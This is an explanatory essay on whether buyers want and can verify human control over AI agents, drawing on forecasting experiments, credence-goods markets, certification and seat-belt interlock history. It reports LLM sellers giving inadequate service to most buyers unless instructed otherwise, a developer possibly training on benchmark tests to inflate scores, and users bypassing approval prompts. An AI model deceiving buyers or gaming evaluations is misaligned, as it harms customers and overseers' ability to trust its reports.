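Even delayed ratings would miss some of the worst cases. A user who still believes in an imaginary surveillance plot a month later would probably give the conversation another thumbs-up. Someone would have to check the belief against the facts to detect the harm, and a company that relies on user ratings has no routine way to do that.

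## How much control do people want over an algorithm?

A thumbs-up records only that somebody liked a reply, so psychologists' experiments are a more direct measure of what people would give up to keep control of a decision. In most of these experiments, people make forecasts using either their own judgment or an algorithm, usually a statistical formula, and earn more if the forecasts are accurate. The results include the strongest evidence that people will refuse a good product because it gives them no control, but they also suggest that a very small amount of control is enough to change people's minds.

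### Seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined that term for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model did the same with the same details. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how far off they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

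People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who could compare it with the human forecaster, 83% had seen the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to choose it. In a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made people less likely to use it. Seeing a person's larger errors mostly didn't make them less likely to choose that person. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who shrugs off their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

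Users see many of the mistakes that AI products make. A shop owner who watches an AI refund agent pay two false claims may go back to having clerks decide refunds, even if the clerks used to pay four. If giving the owner some control would prevent this, the vendor has a good commercial reason to offer it.

### How little control was enough

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), the same researchers tested that remedy. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each. They told everyone that a statistical model was available and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between using the model for all 20 students and relying on their own forecasts without seeing the model's. The researchers varied how much participants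 could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

A second study, with 816 people recruited online, used the same task with tighter limits.

| Study | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| 1 | Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
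| 2 | Move each one by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Move each one by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In the first study, an adjustable model had more than twice as many users as a fixed one. If the same were true of AI products, the growth disadvantage *s* in the market-share model would be negative, and competition would favour products that give people control.

But the second study found that people hardly cared how much control they got. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between the loosest and tightest limits, but cutting the permitted adjustment by 80% clearly didn't remove most of its appeal. People also didn't use all the control they had. Those allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so even a full adjustment in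 the right direction would have corrected only about a ninth of a typical error.

This control was close to nominal, and it raised the share of people who used the model from 47% to 68%. A vendor could similarly let a clerk change any payment a refund agent makes by up to 2%, which is $3.60 on the $180 coat. Clerks might well prefer that agent to one they couldn't adjust at all, but they still couldn't stop a false claim.

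The tight limits helped the participants, though, because the model forecast better than they did. In the second round of a third study, people who had chosen to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who had chosen to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgment. So letting people make small adjustments can be a harmless way to get them to use a better tool. It would do harm if the tool were worse than its users, or if it made rare but very large mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people might refuse a much less accurate model, and they didn't test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

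### Choosing again after experience

The third study is the closest of the three to a market because its 818 participants tried one method and then chose among competing ones. For the first ten forecasts, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, others could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and the rest could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one.

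Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose whether to make ten more using the model alone, their own judgment alone, or the model with adjustments. In every group, more than 80% used the model in some form, although they had just seen it err. A majority of each group, between 51% and 74%, chose the model with adjustments.

In the study, having control also seems to have made some people readier to give it up, much as experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand. Of the people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. Dietvorst and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad they were at forecasting.

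### Control and explanation

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic experiment with a different task and tested whether an explanation could replace control. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average. When people could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose the model, compared with 51% when they couldn't change them.

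Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. Of those, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't see the graphs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The graphs may still have improved accuracy slightly, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they observed. If the result for people's choice of the model holds for AI products, features that only inform people will attract fewer buyers than features that let them change something.

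The experiment confirms that people want some control, but not that they are indifferent to how much. It offered a choice under only one limit, 50 bicycles, which gave people much more than token control because it is over 60% of the model's average error. Dietvorst and colleagues did repeat their own finding of indifference by varying how many forecasts people could overrule.

Some people may also have used their control over the bicycle forecasts to improve them. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts, and Bohlen and colleagues think access helped them find and correct its shortcomings. Luck must account for part of this, since someone making small random changes will sometimes beat the model too.

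### Is resistance to algorithms fading?

People sometimes give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had. The same preference appeared for predictions about hit songs and romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result on attraction, and the academics on average expected the opposite.

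These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues studied people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. They are also mostly compatible with a wish for control, because someone who moves 45% of the way towards the advice has found a better adviser but is still making the decision.

The evidence that people want control was weaker in another experiment, where they had to stake a bonus on a single estimate and couldn't combine sources. Most chose the algorithm's estimate, 88% over another participant's and 66% over their own. The majority who chose it over their own gave up their say altogether, but only on one question about airline passengers, with at most $1 at stake.

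Seventy professionals in American national security, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. If professional buyers behave the same way, they may insist on an override more than consumers do, and get worse results from it.

Two meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that resistance to AI is small and shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had fallen almost to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments about how competent AI is. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results that compared AI with a person doing the same task. It found an average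 aversion of 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the typical response to AI at about the 44th percentile of responses to a person. Acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year, and at that rate the gap would close in seven or eight years.

Li and colleagues also describe a larger meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It considers how capable people think AI is at a task and how much they think the task needs to be tailored to the individual.

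None of this shows that demand for control is disappearing. The meta-analyses mainly measure whether people accept AI, not how much control they want over it, and people want control over human decision-makers too. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by offering some people another participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41% for the human forecaster, and from 46% to 69% for the model. If the wish for control isn't specific to machines, it could outlast the discomfort with AI. But people let accountants and brokers make many decisions without consulting them, and they may come to treat AI agents the same way.

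Li and colleagues examined human involvement and found that it made no significant difference to acceptance. Their category ranges from supplying data to adjusting the system by hand. Supplying data is a chore, while being able to change the result gives people control, so the two effects could cancel out. This could explain why the finding seems to contradict the forecasting experiments.

### Trading control for a better result

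In all three of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people could keep some control without having to give anything up for it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, made people weigh control against a better outcome. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, and the researchers varied what each one offered. With control, the expert or algorithm recommended an investment and the participant decided whether to release the money. Without it, the money left the account automatically. Deciding whether to release the money is much closer to an approval step than adjusting a forecast is.

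In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. An expected profit of 21% instead of 3% shifted their preference 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while control shifted it by only half a point. In the second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest, and control had no detectable effect.

In the third experiment, 210 people imagined that a dating service was choosing someone for them to meet. Control now moved them 1.7 points towards the algorithm, more than the 1.3 points from raising the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95%. Control over the human matchmaker had effects of about the same size.

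| Decision | Effect of control on preference for the algorithm | Effect of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Real £1 investment | No significant effect | 2.0 points |
| Imagined date | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |

People therefore seem to want more control over personal decisions than financial ones. This is consistent with Claude users liking a verdict on their partner, because they could still ignore it, whereas the dating service without control would have made the decision for them.

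The financial results probably understate the demand for control. Returns from competing products rarely differ as much as 3% and 21%, and a vendor offering 4% might not persuade many people to give up control. The £1 also came from the researchers, and the investment lasted about a minute, so participants had little to lose and almost nothing to judge before pressing the button. People investing their own savings might care much more about control. Still, Schaap and colleagues show that a large enough improvement in results can outweigh control, at least when the results are financial. This matters for approval steps because AI agents keep improving, and vendors can advertise the improvement.

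### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

Employees have a non-psychological reason to want an override. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a worker sees an algorithm's forecast and then predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker is either strong (more accurate than the algorithm) or weak (less accurate). The worker knows which, but the manager doesn't. The firm would do best if strong workers followed their own judgment and weak ones followed the algorithm.

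If only strong workers overrode the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of skill, so weak workers would start overriding it too. But the manager also sees the outcome and notices who was wrong, so in the equilibrium Weitzner describes, weak workers override the algorithm in only some of the cases where they disagree with it.

Suppose that strong workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 75% and weak workers 60%, and that the two kinds of worker are equally common. With these numbers, the model predicts that weak workers override the algorithm in about two thirds of their disagreements with it, even though it is right in two thirds of those cases. This makes them right about 65% of the time, compared with 75% if they always followed the algorithm. The firm's average accuracy is then about 78%, compared with 82.5% if weak workers always followed the algorithm and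 75% if the algorithm made every decision.

The override in this example passes three of the four tests of survival, since the firm offers it by default and workers use it. It does less well on the fourth, effectiveness, because many overrides replace a correct forecast with a wrong one. A manager who measured this might restrict the override to workers with a good record, or remove it. But workers with this motive would not settle for a 2-percentile adjustment, because a change that small can't show their skill. For example, a clerk who worries about being replaced needs to be able to reject a refund.

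Weitzner doesn't test the model with new data, but cites studies that fit it. In one study of American judges, 90% did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. In another, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who relied on a computer's recommendation. However, the judges may just have made mistakes, and the patients' ratings show that doctors have something to fear, but not that they act on it. Career worries also can't explain the forecasting experiments, where the participants had no boss to impress.

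### From forecasts to actions

An agent that pays refunds differs from a forecasting model in some ways that could make people want more control and others that could make them want less. Mistakes are harder to undo once an agent has acted, which should make people want more. Li and colleagues found some support for this. Acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for AI that carried out decisions than for AI that only advised, after adjusting for other differences between the studies, and 0.17 lower without adjusting. Either gap is larger than the average aversion to AI, and the general rise in acceptance, at 0.02 standard deviations a year, would take between eight and seventeen years to offset it. But these estimates compare different studies, which may also differ in ways that Li and colleagues couldn't adjust for.

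The experiments also differ from an approval step in how much time control takes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, people who chose the model had to enter a forecast for every student even when they couldn't change the model's, so giving up control saved them no work. An approval step makes the user wait, read and click. The forecasting experiments therefore measure how much people like control when it takes no extra time, and they probably overstate how many would keep an approval step through a working day. They also ended after 20 forecasts, too few for anyone to get as tired of the task as a clerk with hundreds of refunds to approve.

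The finding about small amounts of control is the hardest to apply to agents. People can easily adjust a forecast slightly, but a clerk can't approve 2% of a payment. The nearest equivalent might be an agent that asks for approval of one action in fifty, or one that shows a "stop" button for three seconds before it pays. If users of agents are like the people in these experiments, many would accept either as enough control. Asking about one action in fifty could be a sensible design if the agent chose the right action, but three seconds would be too little time for the clerk to read the complaint.

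## Can buyers tell whether a control feature works?

A shop owner can see in a demonstration that an AI refund agent has a stop button, but it is much harder to tell whether the button will ever prevent a wrong payment. If buyers want control but can't tell which features provide it, vendors have a reason to sell features that only appear to.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because people can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because people find out how good it is by drinking it. With a credence good, buyers may be unable to judge it even after using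 it. A driver whose car runs again after a repair may never learn whether the car needed the new part.

Some buyers of credence goods don't know what they need, like the driver, and others don't know what they got, like a shopper who buys tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. A shop that pays a vendor's staff to review its refunds could have both problems, because it may not know whether the refunds need a human reviewer or whether anyone read them.

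A single control feature usually has qualities of all three kinds:

| Feature | Visible before buying | Clear from ordinary use | Often unclear even after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | There is a button | How long approvals take | Whether the reviewer reads the cases |
| Audit trail | There is a log | How easily staff can search it | Whether it is complete |
| Explanation | The agent gives one | Whether clerks can follow it | Whether it gives the real reason |
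| Automated permission check | The vendor offers one | How often it blocks harmless payments | How many harmful payments it misses |

Some mistakes are also easier to notice in everyday use than others. A customer will complain if the clerk rejects a valid claim, but not if the clerk pays them $180 for a false one. The clerk may not notice the second mistake either, just as most of the paid testers of Claude Code approved a clearly dangerous command.

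### How imitations drive out real features

Suppose a real control feature costs a vendor 10 to supply and an imitation costs 2. Buyers value the real feature at 30 and the imitation at nothing, but they can't tell the two apart.

Suppose a real control feature costs a vendor 10 to provide and is worth 30 to a buyer, while an imitation costs 2 and is worth nothing, and buyers can't tell them apart. At a price of 20, a vendor earns 10 on the real feature and 18 on the imitation. If half the vendors imitate, the feature is worth 15 to a buyer on average, so buyers won't pay 20. At a price of 15, the real feature earns 5 and the imitation earns 13, so more vendors switch to imitating. Once fewer than one vendor in three sells the real feature, buyers will pay less than 10, and the remaining honest vendors lose money on every sale. They leave, and buyers stop paying for the feature, so buyers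 and honest vendors lose the gain of 20 they could have shared on each sale.

George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. Such a collapse limits what committed buyers can achieve. In the market-share model, 30% of buyers refused any agent without an approval step, which kept the share of agents with one from falling below 30%. If those buyers can't judge what an approval button does, they can still keep the share of agents with a button at 30% or more, but they can't ensure that the buttons work.

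Penalties can prevent the collapse. An imitator saves 8, so if one imitation in ten is detected, a penalty of 80 costs the imitator 8 on average and removes the gain. In general, the penalty has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. If only one in a hundred is detected, the penalty has to be at least 800, which is more than 26 times what any buyer would pay for the feature. A small vendor might go bankrupt before paying it.

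### When sellers stay honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that a market for credence goods can work well under three conditions:

- Customers are alike.
- Diagnosing a problem and fixing it together is much cheaper than doing them separately, so customers stay with the seller who made the diagnosis.
- Either buyers can verify which service they received, or sellers are liable if a service is too cheap to solve the problem.

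If buyers can verify which service they received, a seller can set prices that leave it no reason to provide the wrong one. Suppose a cheap service costs the seller 2 and an expensive one costs 6. A seller who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way. A seller who charges 5 and 7 earns 3 on the cheap service and only 1 on the expensive one, so a careful buyer would expect to get the cheap one. An AI vendor that offers both human review and an automated check could likewise set prices so that it earns the same on each.

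AI oversight doesn't fit these conditions well. An error costs some shops more than others, as with the T-shirt shop and the jeweller, and a shop usually can't verify that a reviewer has read a case. Liability is the remaining safeguard.

Dulleck and colleagues tested these ideas on 936 students, in groups of four sellers and four buyers who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem and didn't know which. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solution was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers posted their prices, and if a buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a service and charged for it. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

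The researchers created 16 versions of the market by switching liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off. Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, they had to charge the price of the service they actually provided. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but not find out how those sellers had treated other buyers. Competition let buyers choose among all four sellers.

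| Version of the market | Buyers who traded | Big problems given the cheap service | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

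Liability made by far the largest difference. Without safeguards, buyers earned an average of 1.0 points per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. With liability they earned 2.1, even though they paid higher prices. Competition lowered prices, which drew in more buyers, but it didn't make sellers more honest.

Verifiability did nothing on its own because sellers rarely chose prices that would keep them honest. They most often charged 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which earned them 4 and 2 respectively. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that sellers liked these prices because an honest seller would split the gains equally with the buyer. Verifiability worked better when combined with reputation and competition, but more than a third of the buyers with big problems still got a service that couldn't solve them. That version of the experiment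 is probably closer to the AI market.

In the version of the experiment without safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating. Some AI vendors may do the same, but buyers would still need a way to identify them.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability would work in practice. Its rules prevented liable sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, whereas a real buyer would have to prove the failure in court. Buyers in the experiment also learned after every round whether the service had worked, but a shop with an incomplete log isn't told that anything is missing.

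### Experiments with AI sellers

AI agents may increasingly do the buying and selling. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports on nearly the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. In the 16-round competitive markets without liability or verifiability, sellers with no stated objective chose the cheap service for between 87% and almost 100% of big problems, compared with 64% to 73% for the students. The AI buyers kept trading once prices were low enough and did little to punish cheating.

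When the researchers told the sellers to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller, the rate fell to between 3% and 6%. So a seller's honesty depended largely on one line of instructions that the buyers couldn't see. These sellers also charged so little that they lost money on average, which no real vendor could keep doing.

When buyers could recognise sellers, their combined earnings over 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184 if the sellers had no stated objective. If the sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, the buyers' earnings fell from $160 to $55, about half of what they would have earned by not trading. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models may be shrewder at both buying and selling, so buyers may not do any better.

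Showing buyers the instructions can help a great deal. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its objective. Human buyers then picked a seller or stayed out. Without liability or verifiability, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested AI seller when they couldn't see its objective, probably because it charged less. When they could see it, 11% did, and the share who chose an AI seller that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Market income rose from 52% to 74% of its maximum.

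This is good evidence that people will choose a seller that looks after their interests if they can identify one. But the researcher guaranteed that the disclosures were true. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see the objective, so they had no reason to choose one just to impress buyers. A vendor can easily write "designed to keep you in control" on its website, so buyers need someone to check the claim.

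### Certificates and labels

A certifier could test control features and label the ones that pass, much as crash-test programmes rate cars. How much a label tells a buyer depends on how many imitations are on the market as well as how good the test is. Suppose every real feature passes and so does one imitation in three. If *q* is the share of vendors with the real feature, the chance that a labelled product is real is

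*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/3)

| Vendors with the real feature | Chance that a labelled product is real | What a buyer would pay without a label | What a buyer would pay with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87.5% | 21 | 26.25 |
| 40% | 67% | 12 | 20 |
| 10% | 25% | 3 | 7.5 |

In the last row, even a labelled product sells for less than the real feature's cost of 10, so the label comes too late to save the market.

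These proportions come from an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could delegate any of them to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which a third of the lemons qualified for.

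When three of the ten systems were lemons, the label helped people get about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. With six lemons it added about 0.8, and with nine it made no clear difference. The label helped people choose better systems but didn't make them delegate more often. Another group faced nine lemons and had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty, but still delegated only 58% of their decisions. So a reliable label wouldn't necessarily attract buyers.

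A label also affects what vendors build. Suppose nobody buys unlabelled products. At a price of *P*, the real feature earns *P* − 10, while an imitation that passes certification one time in three earns *P*/3 − 2 on average. The real feature earns more only if the price is above 12. If competition pushes the price down to 11, imitation earns more again, and the certifier would have to catch more than 73% of imitations to prevent it, compared with 67% at a price of 12. So a test strict enough for a young market may be too lax once prices fall.

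Erlei and colleagues review fairly encouraging evidence from other industries, though much of it concerns goods that are easier to judge. Prominent hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and led more customers to choose those with better grades. Public report cards for health care also changed patients' choices, but they encouraged providers to select patients by risk. An AI vendor graded on how many errors its reviewers catch might similarly keep difficult cases out of the test.

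### Audits and benchmarks

An auditor can tell a careful clerk from a careless one by planting only 20 wrong refunds in the queue. If a clerk must catch at least ten to pass, one who normally catches 80% of wrong refunds would fail less than once in 1,000 audits, and one who catches 15% would pass less than once in 1,000.

But the result only applies to the clerk's behaviour during the audit. A clerk who knows the auditor is coming will read more carefully that week, and the next version of the agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot. An auditor whom the vendor hires and can replace also has a reason to plant mistakes that are easy to spot. Surprise audits that the shop pays for would avoid most of these problems, but they cost more than checking that the product has an approval button.

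Dispositions, such as asking when unsure, are even harder to certify. HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure them, and its results show why a single grade would mislead buyers. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall, but they scored lowest of any developer's, at 25%, on respecting a user's unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional benefits. Meta's scored 56%. A buyer who cared most about that behaviour would choose wrongly by relying on the overall result.

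Scores can also change once a buyer adapts the model. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for asking clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered the score. Shops routinely add their own instructions, so their refund agent may not behave like the model in the benchmark.

People also disagree too much about what good behaviour is to settle disputed grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual human graders scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The AI grader scored higher, at 0.58 against the human average. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a leaderboard or a training target. A developer that trained on the published tests could raise its score without changing how its assistant behaves in long conversations, which the benchmark doesn't cover. New tests would make this harder,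 and the researchers have released the software that generates them.

### Warranties

Dulleck and Kerschbamer list warranties among the existing protections against inadequate service. A promise of compensation can deter imitators if it is large enough, and an honest vendor can afford to make it because it will rarely have to pay. If buyers detect one imitation in ten, a money-back guarantee on a feature that sells for 30 costs an imitator only 3 on average, which is less than the 8 it saves. The vendor would have to promise at least 80 to deter imitators, and would then worry about false claims.

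A warranty also works only for things the vendor controls. A vendor can promise that the "reject" button stops the payment and that the log records every refund, but it can't sensibly promise that the shop's clerk will pay attention. Dulleck and colleagues raise the same difficulty about liability in general, since the outcome often depends on the customer's behaviour as well as the seller's.

A vendor that supplies its own reviewers could go further and reimburse the shop for every wrong refund they approve. The shop wouldn't need to know how carefully the reviewers read, because the vendor would bear the loss if they were careless, but someone would still have to discover that a refund was wrong.

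### Large buyers and public failures

Buyers with enough money at stake don't rely on a vendor's word. They run trials, plant errors and compare products. Suppose a proper test costs $2,000 and an AI agent wrongly pays one refund in 60, losing $180 each time. A clerk who catches every wrong refund saves an average of $3 per refund and costs $1, so a working approval step is worth $2 per refund. A marketplace with 50,000 refunds a year could gain up to $100,000 a year from a working approval step and should pay for the test. A shop with 500 refunds could gain at most $1,000, so it would lose money on the test in the first year.

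Small shops benefit from the marketplace's test if they buy the same product with the same settings. They benefit much less if the vendor gives large customers a special version, or if the result depends on how attentive the marketplace's clerks are. A large buyer tests for the errors that cost it money, so a marketplace that takes refunds out of its sellers' accounts has little reason to find out how many of those refunds are wrong.

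Buyers can also learn about quality from failures, when they notice them and can trace them to the product. A programmer notices within minutes that an agent has deleted a database. But a shop may not discover that its log is incomplete until it needs a missing entry in a dispute two years later.

Rare failures make a safeguard hard to judge, even when each failure is obvious. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 contains an attack that a real safeguard would stop and an imitation wouldn't. A shop with 500 requests a year would face one such attack every two years on average, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. Two hundred such shops would together face about 100 attacks a year, enough to compare vendors if the shops shared their records.

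Buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment knew only their own history with each seller, which may partly explain why reputation had so little effect. Reputation had larger effects in similar experiments by other researchers where buyers always discovered cheating. Incident reports could therefore help most with failures that are already easy to recognise, such as deleted files and payments to the wrong account. They would do little to expose a reviewer who approves everything while the agent happens to be right.

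## Has safety sold in the car market?

Car buyers have long had to judge safety features that matter only in rare events. A driver can own a seat belt for ten years without finding out whether it works. Seventy years of sales figures suggest that people will pay for protection that works by itself but often neglect protection they have to operate. This rule is narrower than carmakers' old claim that safety doesn't sell.

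### Ford's 1956 campaign

In 1949 the carmaker Nash put seat belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that people had used only 1,000 of them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, describes Ford's attempt to sell safety with its 1956 models. Stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel were standard, and belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, its main rival, advertised speed and a restyled car.

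Chevrolet pulled ahead, and by March 1956 Ford was advertising style and performance again. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that many in the industry concluded that safety had failed as a selling point.

The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6% fewer, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Its cars looked much like the previous year's, and some Ford officials thought the campaign had rescued a bad year. But Ford's share rose further in 1957, to 30.4%, without a safety campaign. Safety probably didn't drive buyers away, but it may have attracted fewer of them than style did.

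The safety options sold well by the standards of the time. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding and between 11% and 14% ordered belts, depending on which of Ronan's figures is right, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. The padding, which needs nothing from the driver, outsold the belts by at least three to one. But belts also had to go through the car's floor, and dealers charged extra for that, so the two options differed in more than the effort they required from the driver.

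Buyers also couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one. Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and two thirds failed, including belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

### Belts that few people wore

American carmakers made front lap belts standard in 1964, so belts passed the first two tests of survival: carmakers offered them, and every buyer got them by default. But few people used them. Among observed drivers of 1968 to 1971 models, 16% wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9% did in small cities. A decade later, *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) still reported use below 20%.

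In one experiment that Albaum describes, half of 13,000 cable television subscribers saw frequent prime-time messages about seat belts, but they buckled up no more often than the other half. From 1972, new cars had a light and a buzzer that went off for a minute if the driver hadn't buckled up. Belt use was 18% in those cars and 16% in cars without the buzzer, a difference that could be due to chance.

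Lap belts took about two seconds to fasten, and a study of crashes in North Carolina found that they cut serious and fatal injuries by 43%. Some drivers still left them off because they feared being trapped in a burning car. Others probably noticed that nothing happened when they went without a belt, because very few trips end in a crash.

### The car that would not start

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted protection that didn't depend on the driver, such as airbags. When that was delayed, it turned to the ignition interlock for all 1974 models. This is the closest thing in the history of cars to an AI approval step, because the car couldn't start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts.

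The interlock had one sensor in the seat and another in the belt. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver sat down and then either pulled the belt out more than four inches or latched it. The passenger in front had to do the same. The interlock required this order because drivers had silenced the earlier buzzer by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

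NHTSA had done little testing. In its one study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a buzzer, and 23% with neither. But a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the device in a car of their own. The buzzer had made almost no difference in cars that people owned, so NHTSA should have suspected that the interlock's results in rental cars might not hold there either.

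At first the interlock worked very well. Observers in six metropolitan areas recorded these figures:

| Cars | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 models without a reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models with a buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973 models with a buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974 models with an interlock | 59% |

The gain in shoulder belt use was even larger, with 48% of drivers wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt in the 1974 cars, compared with 7% in the 1973 cars.

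Most of the gain didn't last. Many owners disconnected the interlock, often with a mechanic's help. A few years later, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a survey in which 29% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21% of those driving 1976 models, which had no interlock. The surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the interlock's advantage seems to have shrunk from about 31 percentage points to eight.

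Owners also complained to the government. By October 1973 NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that more than 98% were hostile. People who write letters aren't typical, but in a survey of drivers of 1974 cars, at least 29% named the interlock among the features they liked least. Members of Congress told stories of motorists stranded by faulty interlocks and argued that drivers should be free to choose. The House voted 339 to 49 against the requirement, and Time reported that the volume and anger of the mail had impressed members. President Ford signed the repeal in October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect.

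The interlock changed what drivers did, but it lasted about a year. NHTSA replaced it with a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When researchers tested this reminder in rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts, compared with 12.8% without any reminder. The reminder didn't annoy anyone enough to get it repealed, and it was still the legal standard thirty years later.

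Ordinary competition can't explain the interlock's end, because every carmaker had to fit one. Buyers first used tools to disable it in their own cars, then got rid of it through their elected representatives. Like the buyers who disabled the interlock themselves, many programmers got around Claude Code's approval prompts by writing broad rules.

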